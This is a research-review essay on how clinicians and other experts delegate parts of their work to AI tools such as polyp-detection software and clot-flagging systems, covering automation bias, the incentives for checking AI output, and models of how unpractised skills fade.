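The model can produce this pattern. Suppose a hard scan takes the radiologist three times as long to judge or check, and every option's error rate doubles. Accepting the AI's answer still takes 12 seconds. Accepting it unchecked is now the best option when a minute of the radiologist's time is worth more than 1.03 points, compared with 1.67 for an ordinary scan. A radiologist whose minutes are worth 1.2 points would therefore check the AI's answer on ordinary scans but accept it unchecked on hard ones, where it is wrong twice as often.

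The evidence from clinicians is thin. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians predicted which patients would need to go to hospital, and agreed with the AI 86% of the time on average. Their comments while working suggested that the cases the AI got wrong were also much harder to classify. The clinicians with more years of experience complied with the AI more, but with only ten people this could easily be due to chance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, by contrast, the more experienced participants relied on the AI less.

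### Misjudging what one knows

In the model so far, experts know how likely they are to be wrong. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested how well people delegate when they must judge this themselves, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). Working alone, the AI classified items better than the participants did. The two together outperformed the AI alone when the AI decided which items to pass to a person, but not when the person decided which items to pass to the AI.

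*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, in its working-paper version, concludes that dislike or distrust of the AI does not explain why people kept too much work, since participants diligently tried to follow a delegation strategy that the researchers gave them. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, summarises the problem as people misjudging what they know and so delegating the wrong cases.

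How many cases an expert and an AI get right together can depend heavily on which cases the expert hands over, even if the number handed over stays the same. Suppose an expert is right on 80 of 100 cases and an AI on 85, with the AI equally accurate on every kind of case. The expert hands over 20. If these are exactly the 20 the expert would have got wrong, the pair gets 80 + 17 = 97 right. If the expert picks them no better than chance, the pair gets 64 + 17 = 81 right, fewer than the 85 the AI would get right alone.

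Using AI can worsen this self-knowledge. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with access to the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, and people without it 65%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. The pathology staff also felt more confident with AI. They relied on it more when they felt confident while using it, and slightly less when they had been confident in their unaided estimate. An expert's confidence may therefore reflect the AI's answer and be a poor guide to whether that answer needs checking.

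People may also not know how much they delegate. Ma and colleagues found that participants' stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the work, so asking experts how they use AI is probably an unreliable way to find out which parts they still do.

### Why better AI makes checking harder to motivate

An employer could try paying experts who check too little to check more. Work by the economist Gérard Cachon, described in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, explains why this becomes expensive as AI improves. Workers realise that a careful review will rarely find anything, so they put in less effort.

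Suppose careful inspection catches every error but takes effort that a worker values at $2 per case. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for each correct result. Inspecting earns the worker extra money only when the AI is wrong. If that happens in 10% of cases, the bonus must be at least $20 to make inspection worthwhile. If it happens in 1%, the employer must offer at least $200 per case to get $2 worth of effort, and a worker who never inspects still collects the bonus 99% of the time.

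Few employers would agree to that. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Wharton Human AI Research, says they might rationally delay adopting better AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Knowledge at Wharton's piece of the same title warns that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This may be too pessimistic for medicine, where many doctors would check for the patient's sake. But even a doctor who cares only about patients has to consider whether a minute spent checking would do more good with another patient.

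The radiologist's example shows the same effect without bonuses. Suppose a better AI lowers the error rates to 2.5% for the second opinion, 3% for checking and 4% for accepting. At one point per minute, the radiologist used to check and now accepts. Patients are still better off because the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, but the radiologist no longer practises the skill that checking required.

An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua suggests that better AI can lead people to put in less effort. Yao reports that recruiters given a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. A popular account quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024) says the study had 181 recruiters, and that those with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with poorer AI or none.

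Rewards can work when they come with quick feedback. In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents plus a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they were judging the answers better, not just rejecting more of them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the money and how much from the feedback. A radiologist may wait months to learn that they missed a cancer on a scan, or may never find out.

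Employers can also make checking quicker, as Cachon recommends. If checking took the radiologist one minute instead of two, accepting the AI's answer unchecked would be the best choice only when a minute was worth more than 3.75 points, up from 1.67. But checking would also replace the second opinion at a lower value of time, 0.5 points per minute, down from 0.67. Quicker checking would thus protect patients from unchecked errors but give experts less practice at judging unaided.

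### Experts who ignore good advice

A model in which busy people gradually rely more on AI does not easily explain why so many experts use it too little. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Rajpurkar and colleagues, for example, radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight.

Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told Wharton Human AI Research that the radiologists also didn't take into account that they and the AI were often looking at the same evidence. Suppose a radiologist who starts at even odds sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and the AI also says 60%. If the two had independent evidence, the combined odds would be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. If both are reacting to the same shadow, the chance should stay at 60%. Counting the shadow twice does the most harm when the AI is unsure, because two weak readings of one clue then look like strong evidence.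 Neither this mistake nor giving the AI too little weight saves any time, so the value of the radiologists' time can't explain them.

The model also assumes that AI saves time. Huang and colleagues illustrated it with one clinician's records from a chest X-ray dataset that Agarwal's group had collected. The clinician's average recorded time per case was longer with AI than without. Delegation looked faster only after the researchers subtracted an estimate of the time spent using the interface.

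Some underuse does fit the model if experts can also ignore the AI. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites a field study of three radiology departments. In two of them, radiologists found it so burdensome to reconcile the AI's advice with their own judgement that they stopped using the AI. Suppose the radiologist in the example could also judge alone, in three minutes with a 4% error rate. Judging alone would then be the best choice whenever a minute was worth between 0.5 and 1 point. Being busy can therefore lead an expert to drop the AI or to defer to it, depending on which is quicker.

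Pressure can also affect how people feel about AI. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians under heavy mental load were more likely to reject an algorithm's advice in order to preserve their autonomy, and *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* lists a study in which a higher workload reduced clinicians' trust in AI. *MDEF-AI*, by contrast, cites evidence that high mental load increases reliance, and notes that over-reliance and under-reliance occur in the same clinics.

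In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, doctors with at least 11 years of experience were less easily misled by wrong advice than medical students were, and less likely to stick to their own wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. Underuse therefore shouldn't be blamed on senior doctors being stubborn.

### Liability and habit

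In the model, all errors are equally bad, but a clinician may fear some more than others. A doctor who overrides a correct AI warning leaves a record that a lawyer can find, while one who follows a wrong warning may have to explain why they didn't think for themselves. *SimClinician* reports that where professionals lack clear standards, fear for their reputation often leads them to resist even correct recommendations. The law can change these incentives. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models how courts should divide liability between an AI's manufacturer, who chooses how accurate to make it, and its user. If users bear little of the liability for an error, they have less reason to spend time on checking.

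The model also assumes that past habits don't affect present choices, so it predicts that the radiologist will go back to judging first when the clinic is quiet again and time is less scarce. An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues suggests that people may not switch back easily. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. After working under the timer, they kept working in much the same way without it, and were considerably faster than people who had not yet seen the timer. Some of that speed probably came from practice at the puzzles. But if clinicians behave similarly, a shortcut they adopt during a busy period could last well after it ends.

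## Which parts experts hand over, and how this changes with experience of the tool

If busy experts hand over whatever AI does fastest, as the cost model predicts, a doctor with CADe should be tempted to stop looking for polyps and wait for the software to mark them. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, about how they had used CADe. The researchers chose doctors in early, middle and late career, and interviewed each for 30 to 45 minutes after a randomised trial of the software.

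### What endoscopists say they delegate

CADe can take over little except noticing polyps, so the doctors differed mainly in how much of the noticing they left to it. Barkun and colleagues describe three levels. In primary delegation, the doctor treats an alert as the first evidence of a polyp and responds at once. In supervisory delegation, the doctor looks for polyps and keeps the software running as a "safety net". In minimal delegation, the doctor ignores the software or leaves it off. None of the 13 doctors relied solely on CADe to detect polyps.

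Early-career doctors relied on CADe most. They described it as extra eyes, said it made them less afraid of missing something, and often responded to every alert, even for tiny polyps that may not matter clinically. Mid-career doctors inspected the bowel themselves and used the alerts selectively, for example to return to a doubtful area or to find a polyp again. Most late-career doctors had stopped using CADe. They found the alerts distracting, and several tried it again every few months without changing their minds. Two of the 13, both mainly involved in research or new techniques, did not fit this pattern.

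False alarms help explain why experienced doctors delegated so little. Barkun and colleagues cite studies that found 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them brief. A doctor who has to glance at each one saves little effort by delegating, especially if the software rarely finds a polyp the doctor would have missed. Mid-career doctors said it took them a long time to learn which alerts to ignore, and in their case experience with the tool led to less delegation.

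The contrast between early-career and senior doctors reflects their experience of colonoscopy, not of the tool. The researchers interviewed each doctor once, so they can't tell whether today's early-career doctors will come to ignore most alerts as their seniors do. The seniors learned to find polyps before CADe existed and could judge the alerts against their own skill. A doctor who has always worked with the software may never gain the confidence to judge its alerts this way.

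Barkun and colleagues, who did not measure skill, warn that heavy reliance on CADe might overshadow a young doctor's own pattern recognition, and that excessive reliance could be a sign of automation bias and potential deskilling. They recommend that early-career doctors practise both with and without it. If their account is right, experienced doctors, who have the most skill to lose, delegate the least, and the greater danger is that younger doctors fail to learn.

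Interviews can also miss the most important kind of delegation. A doctor who thinks of CADe as a safety net may therefore look a little less carefully, and probably wouldn't notice doing so. Ma and colleagues' experiment suggested that records of behaviour are a better guide than interviews.

### Five years of blood-clot scans

The largest set of such records comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026). It covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. For each scan, a radiologist checks hundreds of cross-sectional images of the chest. A US hospital system introduced software to look for these clots at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and the data include scans signed by 389 radiologists before and after it arrived.

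When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displayed an orange alert with a preview of the suspicious spot. Otherwise the scan kept its place and showed a grey indicator. For the typical radiologist, nearly all the alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so they mostly used the software while reading it.

The radiologists agreed with 97% of the software's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected about 30% of the positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of the scans the software had marked negative, and this share hardly changed over five years.

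Career experience made no clear difference to how often radiologists accepted positive flags. Those who had left medical school at least 21 years earlier accepted 81%, and those who had left six to ten years earlier accepted 87%, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The number of scans a radiologist read and the time of day also had no clear effect on how often they rejected a flag. Women rejected 12% of flags and men 18%, a difference that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do not explain.

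### Why the radiologists rejected fewer flags

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that the radiologists learned how reliable the software was, or that they gradually stopped questioning it. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are right, and that in the first year the radiologists reject all 12 wrong ones along with 18 of the right ones.

| | Right flags rejected (of 88) | Wrong flags rejected (of 12) | All flags rejected |
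|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 18 | 12 | 30% |
| Second year, if they learned | 0 | 12 | 12% |
| Second year, if they deferred more | 7 | 5 | 12% |

The overall rejection rate is the same whether radiologists learned or just deferred more. Those who learned would now make no mistakes on flagged scans, while those who just deferred more would accept seven wrong flags, so seven patients might receive blood-thinning drugs they don't need.

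To tell learning from deference, researchers would need to know which flags were right. A panel of specialists could reread a sample of flagged scans without seeing the software's result or the original report. If the radiologists are learning, they should reject fewer right flags over time but keep rejecting wrong ones at a high rate, whereas if they are deferring, they should reject fewer of both. The hospital could also insert a few deliberately wrong flags into test cases each year and count how many the radiologists catch.

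Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention a third possibility, that hospitals reward radiologists for agreeing with the software because a missed clot can lead to a lawsuit. A radiologist might then accept a flag without believing it. Researchers could detect this by asking radiologists to record a private judgement before the alert appears and comparing it with the final report.

Follow-up scans give only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the software was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days after the radiologist rejected the software's flag. On that second scan, the radiologist and the software both detected a clot in 31% of cases, and neither did in 65%. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 26 such patients. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

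Some of the fall may have occurred because the flags came to match what radiologists would have diagnosed anyway, perhaps through a change in the mix of hospitals, patients or radiologists. The software flagged about 11% of scans, so if radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 flags only because they had changed their minds, the share of scans diagnosed with a clot should have risen by about two percentage points. The researchers saw no discernible change in that share, which was 10.1% before the software arrived and 10.3% with it. However, monthly rates varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a rise of two points.

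Radiologists also varied widely around this average. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero. The 95th percentile, which represents the most sceptical radiologists, fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year and then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then regained their independence. But the percentiles don't follow the same people from year to year, and they are based on few cases. A radiologist reading the median of 5.4 scans a month would see about seven flags a year, so a single rejection would change their rate by 14 percentage points.

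### How closely they looked at the flags

The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the preview image in an alert. The researchers used this as a measure of engagement and divided 153 radiologists into four groups. Agreement with positive flags was 81% in the group that looked at about 8% of previews, 88% in the group that looked at 18%, 91% in the group that looked at 26%, and 81% in the group that looked at 45%.

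One interpretation is that the least engaged radiologists relied on their own reading and paid little attention to the alerts, while the most engaged examined the evidence and found reasons to reject some of it. Both groups would then disagree with the software equally often, so a hospital couldn't use agreement rates to find out who is checking the software's output.

The researchers did not know which flags were correct, so the radiologists in the group that agreed most could have been the best judges or the most deferential. Cursor activity is also an imperfect measure of checking, because a radiologist can verify a flag thoroughly by opening the full scan without touching the preview.

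### The search of unmarked scans

Checking a negative result means searching the whole scan, so a radiologist who accepts negatives unchecked has handed over most of the work. This would save more time than accepting positive flags unchecked and would be harder to notice. Agreement with 97% of negative results therefore looks worrying.

But radiologists who searched every scan would also agree with nearly all the software's negative results, because about nine scans in ten contain no clot. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 scans, 200 show a clot. The software and a radiologist each read all the scans without access to the other's answers. Each finds 95% of the clots and wrongly reports a clot in 1.5% of the scans that have none. The radiologist would then agree with 98% of the software's negative results and 83% of its positive ones. These figures are very close to those from the hospitals,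 although the radiologist in the example delegated nothing to the software.

In the same example, the software misses ten clots. A radiologist who searches every scan finds nine or ten of them, and so agrees with 98% of the software's negative results. One who searches half of the unflagged scans agrees with 99%. One who accepts every negative result without looking finds none of the missed clots and agrees with 100%. The agreement rate is a poor measure of delegation, because it rises by only two percentage points when the radiologist stops searching unflagged scans altogether.

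Radiologists had not entirely stopped searching for clots themselves. In 1.6% of the scans in the hospital records, about 1,000 in all, they diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged. Some of these diagnoses were probably wrong. When these patients had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot, though treatment might have dissolved some of the clots by then.

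Patient deaths did not change noticeably after the rollout, but mortality is too insensitive a measure to show whether radiologists have stopped searching for clots themselves. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that more than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. If radiologists in the example stopped searching unflagged scans, they would miss about five more clots per 1,000 patients. Assuming a 20-point difference in death rates, those misses would add about one death to the roughly 50 per 1,000 patients that the study recorded within 30 days.

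A better test would add scans with known clots that the software has missed and count how many of those clots the radiologists find. Researchers could also compare the time radiologists spend on unflagged scans before and after they start using the software. The time in the hospital records runs from the doctor's order to the diagnosis. It averages more than three and a half hours, so most of it is waiting.

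### Where radiologists look when AI marks the image

Eye tracking shows more directly how radiologists search an image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists reading 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. They read with and without software that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

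With the software, the experts' eyes rested on or near 9.5% of the breast, down from 11.1% without it. They looked at the region of the cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and took about 30 seconds per examination either way. Their accuracy, measured as the chance that they would rate a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 93% to 97%.

Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is reasonable when the software marks the right places. The reduced coverage could do harm when the software misses a cancer, because the radiologist has spent less time on the part of the breast where the cancer is. In the pilot study led by Chen, readers also looked slightly less with AI, and they caught far fewer of the cancers the AI missed.

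*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on coverage. Three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions and then, at least two weeks later, without boxes. On the X-rays where a box correctly marked a lesion, they looked at about ten percentage points more of the lungs with the boxes than without, and spent about five seconds longer on each X-ray. They reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes and then seem to have kept looking.

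The order of the sessions could explain some of this. The radiologists always read with boxes first, so by the second session they had practised the task and may have remembered some films. Mammograms and chest X-rays also differ. The researchers had also told the radiologists that the boxes would be right about 80% of the time, which gave them good reason to keep searching.

The coverage figures come only from films with a correct box, so they don't show how the radiologists searched when a lesion had no box. Their answers on those films are better evidence. Twelve films with a lesion and 48 healthy films had no box. In the session without boxes on display, one radiologist was right on 8 of the 12 films with lesions and 31 of the 48 healthy ones. In the session with boxes, the same radiologist was right on 2 of the 12 and 47 of the 48.

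This radiologist seems to have treated the absence of a box as evidence that the film was healthy. The habit raised correct answers from 39 to 49 out of 60, but missed lesions rose from four to ten. In real screening, where healthy films are much more common, the gain in overall accuracy would hide the missed lesions even more. The other two radiologists did slightly better on the 12 unmarked lesions in the session with boxes. With so few radiologists and films, the contrast shows only that people can respond very differently to the same marks.

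Researchers know less about how CADe affects the way endoscopists search during a live colonoscopy. *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, a study registered by Radboud University Medical Center, had endoscopists wear eye-tracking glasses during procedures on 52 patients. The study is complete, but the investigators do not appear to have published its results.

A narrower search could matter a good deal there. AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes a trial in which 400 patients had a colonoscopy either with or without a system that tracked the doctor's gaze and gave feedback on it. The ADR was 53.3% with the feedback and 39.2% without. The trial did not test CADe, but it shows that where doctors look can affect how many adenomas they find.

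### Radiologists who questioned the AI, and those who ignored it

Experts might protect their skill by doing the whole task first and then investigating each disagreement with the AI. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines how often this happens. The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital. The radiologists used AI as a second opinion when looking for lung and breast cancer and estimating the age of children's bones. The AI's results differed from their judgments in most of the cases observed, and none of the tools provided reasons for its results.

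Only the lung radiologists regularly investigated their disagreements with the AI. When it marked a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and compared earlier scans. One radiologist saw three marks he hadn't expected, rejected one after examining it and added the other two to his report. This thorough checking took extra time in a department that was already busy.

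The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, so they had little time to investigate. Most of the marks were also on tissue they had already judged to be harmless. The bone-age radiologists rarely changed their answers either, even though their software entered its estimate in the report automatically and accepting it would have taken almost no effort. The software gave ages such as 11 years and 8 months, while the radiologists worked in whole years, and they had only one X-ray to re-examine when they disagreed with it.

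Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that experts are more likely to question AI when doing so reduces their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have plenty of other evidence. It may also matter whether the AI helps with the sub-task experts find hardest. The lung radiologists worried most about finding every nodule, and the AI gave them more places to check. The breast radiologists found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer, and their software marked suspicious places but offered no evidence to help them decide.

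The departments also differed in how they used the absence of an AI mark. A lung radiologist who had found no nodules felt much more certain when the AI found none either. A breast radiologist said that she couldn't cancel a biopsy just because the AI hadn't marked the area that concerned her. When the radiologist and the AI have both completed a search, their agreement is a good reason for confidence, as long as expecting the AI to agree doesn't make the radiologist search less carefully.

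One incident suggests that the lung radiologists had come to depend on the tool in some way. When it failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged and then phoned the technician, and read another case while waiting. She then scrolled through the original scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the AI. She could clearly still search a scan herself, but she may no longer have considered her usual search complete.

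Senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways, unlike the endoscopists in the Canadian interviews. The radiologists had to make their own judgment first and could look at the AI's marks when they were ready, whereas CADe interrupts endoscopists throughout the procedure. This may bother experienced endoscopists more because they need its help less. The radiologists in Lebovitz and colleagues' study also had an observer beside them, and might have been less diligent alone.

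### Handing over parts of a less structured task

Reading an image involves a few fairly fixed sub-tasks, but experts divide more open-ended work in their own ways. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which clinicians adopted some parts of an AI's treatment recommendation and rejected or postponed others.

An experiment at Boston Consulting Group examined this kind of choice. According to MIT Sloan, 244 junior associates and consultants had to recommend one of three brands of a fictional company. They had access to GPT-4 but no special instructions on how to work with it. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes the patterns the researchers found in nearly 5,000 exchanges with the AI.

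About 60% of the consultants used AI throughout the task, breaking up the problem, challenging the answers and asking for revisions. The researchers call them cyborgs. Another 14%, the centaurs, used it only for chosen sub-tasks, such as learning about an industry or polishing text they had written. The remaining 27%, the self-automators, handed nearly the whole task to AI.

The centaurs used AI selectively and kept the work on which the answer depended. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a consultant who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, and so still practised applying the method. Self-automators typically pasted all the data into a single prompt, and 44% of them, or about 12% of all participants, submitted the AI's output unchanged.

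Centaurs chose the correct brand most often. Cyborgs checked the AI's answers, but sometimes by asking the AI to check its own work, and its confident justifications persuaded some of them to accept a wrong answer. In effect, they had handed over the checking as well as the analysis. A person can therefore take part in every step without having an independent check on the result.

The consultants chose their own way of working, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already better at the task. Candelon and colleagues also say that centaurs deepened their expertise in the subject, cyborgs developed skill in using AI, and self-automators developed neither. These conclusions are plausible, but one task is too short to show a change in skill.

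A single task also can't show whether people delegate more as they get used to the tool. In a survey of 289 US adults, Wheeler and colleagues found that those who had already used AI for a particular task wanted to hand over more of it. Using the AI may have led them to trust it, or they may have started using it because they already wanted to delegate. The respondents were also members of the public describing imaginary situations. The evidence on experts at work is mixed. Radiologists accepted more of the AI's flags over time, while some endoscopists learned to ignore more of its alerts.

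## How a skill fades when one part of the work is no longer practised

A radiologist who stops searching unflagged scans still reads scans every day, and an endoscopist who waits for CADe's alerts still performs colonoscopies. Each has stopped practising just one part of the work. Psychologists have studied unused skills for more than a century, but mostly in people who stopped doing a whole task. Their results are still the best available guide to how fast the skill for a delegated part might fade.

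### How much people lose, and how fast

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) describes how Swift, an early researcher who experimented on himself, practised typewriting for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained for 11 days. In this and similar experiments, people performed worse after the break but regained the skill faster than they had first learned it. Poor performance after a long break therefore doesn't mean that the whole skill has gone.

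Later researchers combined many such experiments in meta-analyses, which express each loss in standard deviations. Someone of average ability who loses one standard deviation falls to about the 16th percentile of the group's scores at the end of training.

Arthur and colleagues (1998) collected 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel reports that, in their data, skill fell by 0.01 standard deviations after breaks of less than a day and by 1.27 or 1.40 (Tatel gives both) after breaks of more than a year. The figure for breaks of more than a year is very uncertain because it comes from only three results. About half of the 189 results came from breaks of a week or less.

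*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) uses much more data, 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers only skills with a physical component, such as typing or inserting a breathing tube. The table gives its estimates, except for the predicted losses after a year, which come from Tatel's earlier thesis.

| What the test measured | Extra loss per month without practice | Predicted loss after 12 months | Time to lose half of what training had added |
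|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.08 | 1.18 | 6.5 months |
| Speed | 0.06 | 0.90 | 13 months |
| A mixture of both | 0.06 | 1.33 | 11 months |

The results behind these averages vary widely. For accuracy, the length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation between results that was not due to chance. Only 14 of the 493 breaks in Tatel's thesis lasted more than a year. The estimates also describe people who stopped practising after a course of training, who may lose more than a specialist who stops after 20 years of daily work.

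These estimates are also hard to apply to medical images, because Tatel excluded tasks with no substantial physical component, including visual search. They therefore fit steering a colonoscope better than they fit noticing a polyp, the sub-task that doctors can delegate to CADe.

People may lose more skill than published figures show, because they relearn quickly once a test begins and many researchers average several attempts. Tatel recommends using only the first attempt after the break to measure the loss.

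### Well-learned skills and thinking skills

Continuing to practise after becoming proficient seems to protect a skill. Tatel cites a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues, which found that this extra practice, called overlearning, moderately improved retention (by 0.63 standard deviations). Arthur and colleagues found little sign of an effect, but 87% of the studies they reviewed lacked the information needed to measure overlearning.

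Tatel suggests that a skill may fade more slowly once it needs little attention, a stage few people reach during training. An experienced radiologist has probably reached it for some sub-tasks and should lose those skills more slowly than a trainee would. But nobody has established this for AI users, and Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, list the effect of initial skill among the open questions about delegating mental work to AI.

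The kind of skill matters too. In Arthur and colleagues' data, people lost 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. When Tatel repeated the analysis using only skills with a physical component, the loss of accuracy after a week or less was 0.13, compared with about 1 in the original. Much of the rapid early loss may therefore have come from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables.

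Wang's 2010 meta-analysis of workplace training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship between loss and time. In a later version of that work, people lost 0.35 on mainly cognitive tasks but improved by 0.23 on mainly physical ones.

Cognitive tasks are not always complex. Tatel found that people retained complex tasks better than simple ones, perhaps because learning them takes more effort. But the complex tasks were also more often real jobs, and the simple ones laboratory exercises, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. Reading a scan is both complex and mainly cognitive, and the research doesn't support a firm prediction of how well people retain such a skill.

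### A simple model of practice

A small model can show how a skill might respond when an expert practises it less without stopping altogether. It is only an illustration. Let S be the expert's skill at one sub-task, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), and let u be the share of cases in which the expert does that sub-task unaided. Each month, skill changes at the rate

g·u·(1 − S) − f·S

An expert's skill depends on learning and forgetting. Learning is faster when the expert practises more and has more left to learn, and forgetting is faster when there is more to forget. Skill settles where the two balance, at S = g·u ÷ (g·u + f), where S is the level of skill, u is the amount of practice, g is the rate of learning and f is the rate of forgetting. For example, g might be 0.9 per month and f 0.1 per month.

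| Share of cases practised | Level at which skill settles |
|---|---|
| All | 0.90 |
| Four fifths | 0.88 |
| Half | 0.82 |
| One fifth | 0.64 |
| None | 0 |

In this model, a little regular practice preserves most of a skill. An expert who gives up half of their practice loses only 0.08 in skill, while one who practises on just a fifth of cases and then stops loses the remaining 0.64.

This rate of forgetting is realistic for some skills. Without practice, skill halves in about seven months, close to Tatel and Ackerman's 6.5 months for accuracy. The learning rate of 0.9 is a guess. If it were 0.3, halving practice would lower skill from 0.75 to 0.60, almost twice the loss at 0.9.

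Some evidence suggests that occasional practice helps as much as the model implies. Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had a few chances to use a skill during the break, even if the only chance was an earlier test. Tatel found no such benefit for speed, possibly because there were too few studies to detect one.

### The same amount of delegation, spread out or concentrated

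Now suppose a job consists of five equal sub-tasks and an expert delegates a fifth of the work to AI. If the expert delegates a fifth of each sub-task, they still do each one in 80% of cases, and their average skill settles at 0.88. If they delegate one sub-task completely, their skill at the other four stays at 0.90 while their skill at the delegated one falls towards zero. Their average then falls towards 0.72, although they have given up the same amount of practice.

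The average understates the difference when one failed sub-task can ruin the result. Suppose S is the chance of doing a sub-task correctly, and the expert must get all five right without AI. Their chance of success is 59% if they delegate nothing, 52% if they spread the delegation evenly, and eventually zero if they concentrate it.

Selective delegation can therefore be harmless or harmful, depending on whether the expert still practises every part of the work. A radiologist who lets AI read one scan in five barely loses any skill. One who reads every scan but leaves the search for small nodules to the AI could lose the ability to search for them, while remaining just as busy. Similarly, a radiologist who searches ordinary scans but accepts the AI's answer on every hard one gets no practice at the hard ones.

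The model treats sub-tasks as separate, but they aren't entirely. Practice at classifying polyps may help a doctor recognise them during the search, so skill at the delegated search might never fall to zero. But a doctor who has stopped looking for polyps may also become worse at aiming the camera.

Cash and colleagues argue that the damage may be limited to the skills people delegate, leaving basic abilities such as selective attention largely intact. Their evidence is indirect. Training on one mental task usually improves performance on that task but does little for broader abilities, so these abilities seem hard to change. They add that this may not hold for children, or for people who delegate over decades.

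In the simple model, an expert's skill falls from 0.90 to 0.27 in a year without practice, then climbs back to 0.87 after three months of full practice. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, are much more pessimistic about recovery. They assume that people need some remaining skill to learn, so they multiply the learning term by S + 0.01. Someone who has lost nearly all their skill therefore relearns very slowly at first.

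Park and colleagues' equation doesn't quite support their description of such a loss as close to irreversible. They estimate the recovery time from the rate of learning at zero skill, but that rate rises as skill returns. With g at 0.9 and full practice, skill rises from zero to 0.5 in about five months under their equation, compared with less than one month in the simple model. Recovery would take much longer if learning were slower. But Swift's quick return to typewriting suggests that people retain something useful even after their performance has dropped a long way, and neither model includes this.

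### Airline pilots and the parts of flying they gave up

Airline pilots have delegated parts of their work to machines for decades. An autopilot moves the controls, and a flight management computer follows the route, a task pilots once did with charts and radio beacons. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), a safety advisory for airlines in the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for less than five minutes per flight on average.

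In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots from US airlines in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, and all said they had practised hand-flying and beacon navigation extensively in their early training. Eleven still switched off the autopilot at least sometimes to maintain their skills. Only two also switched off the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer. None practised navigating by beacon without the computer.

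The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty. While descending towards the airport without the autopilot or flight director, they strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude in 5 of 48 assignments, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. They made no altitude errors on the approach to the runway, but they had more trouble when they had to abandon the landing and climb away, a busy phase of flight. Under one of the two hand-flying conditions, their speed was off by more than 10 knots in 12 of 32 assignments.

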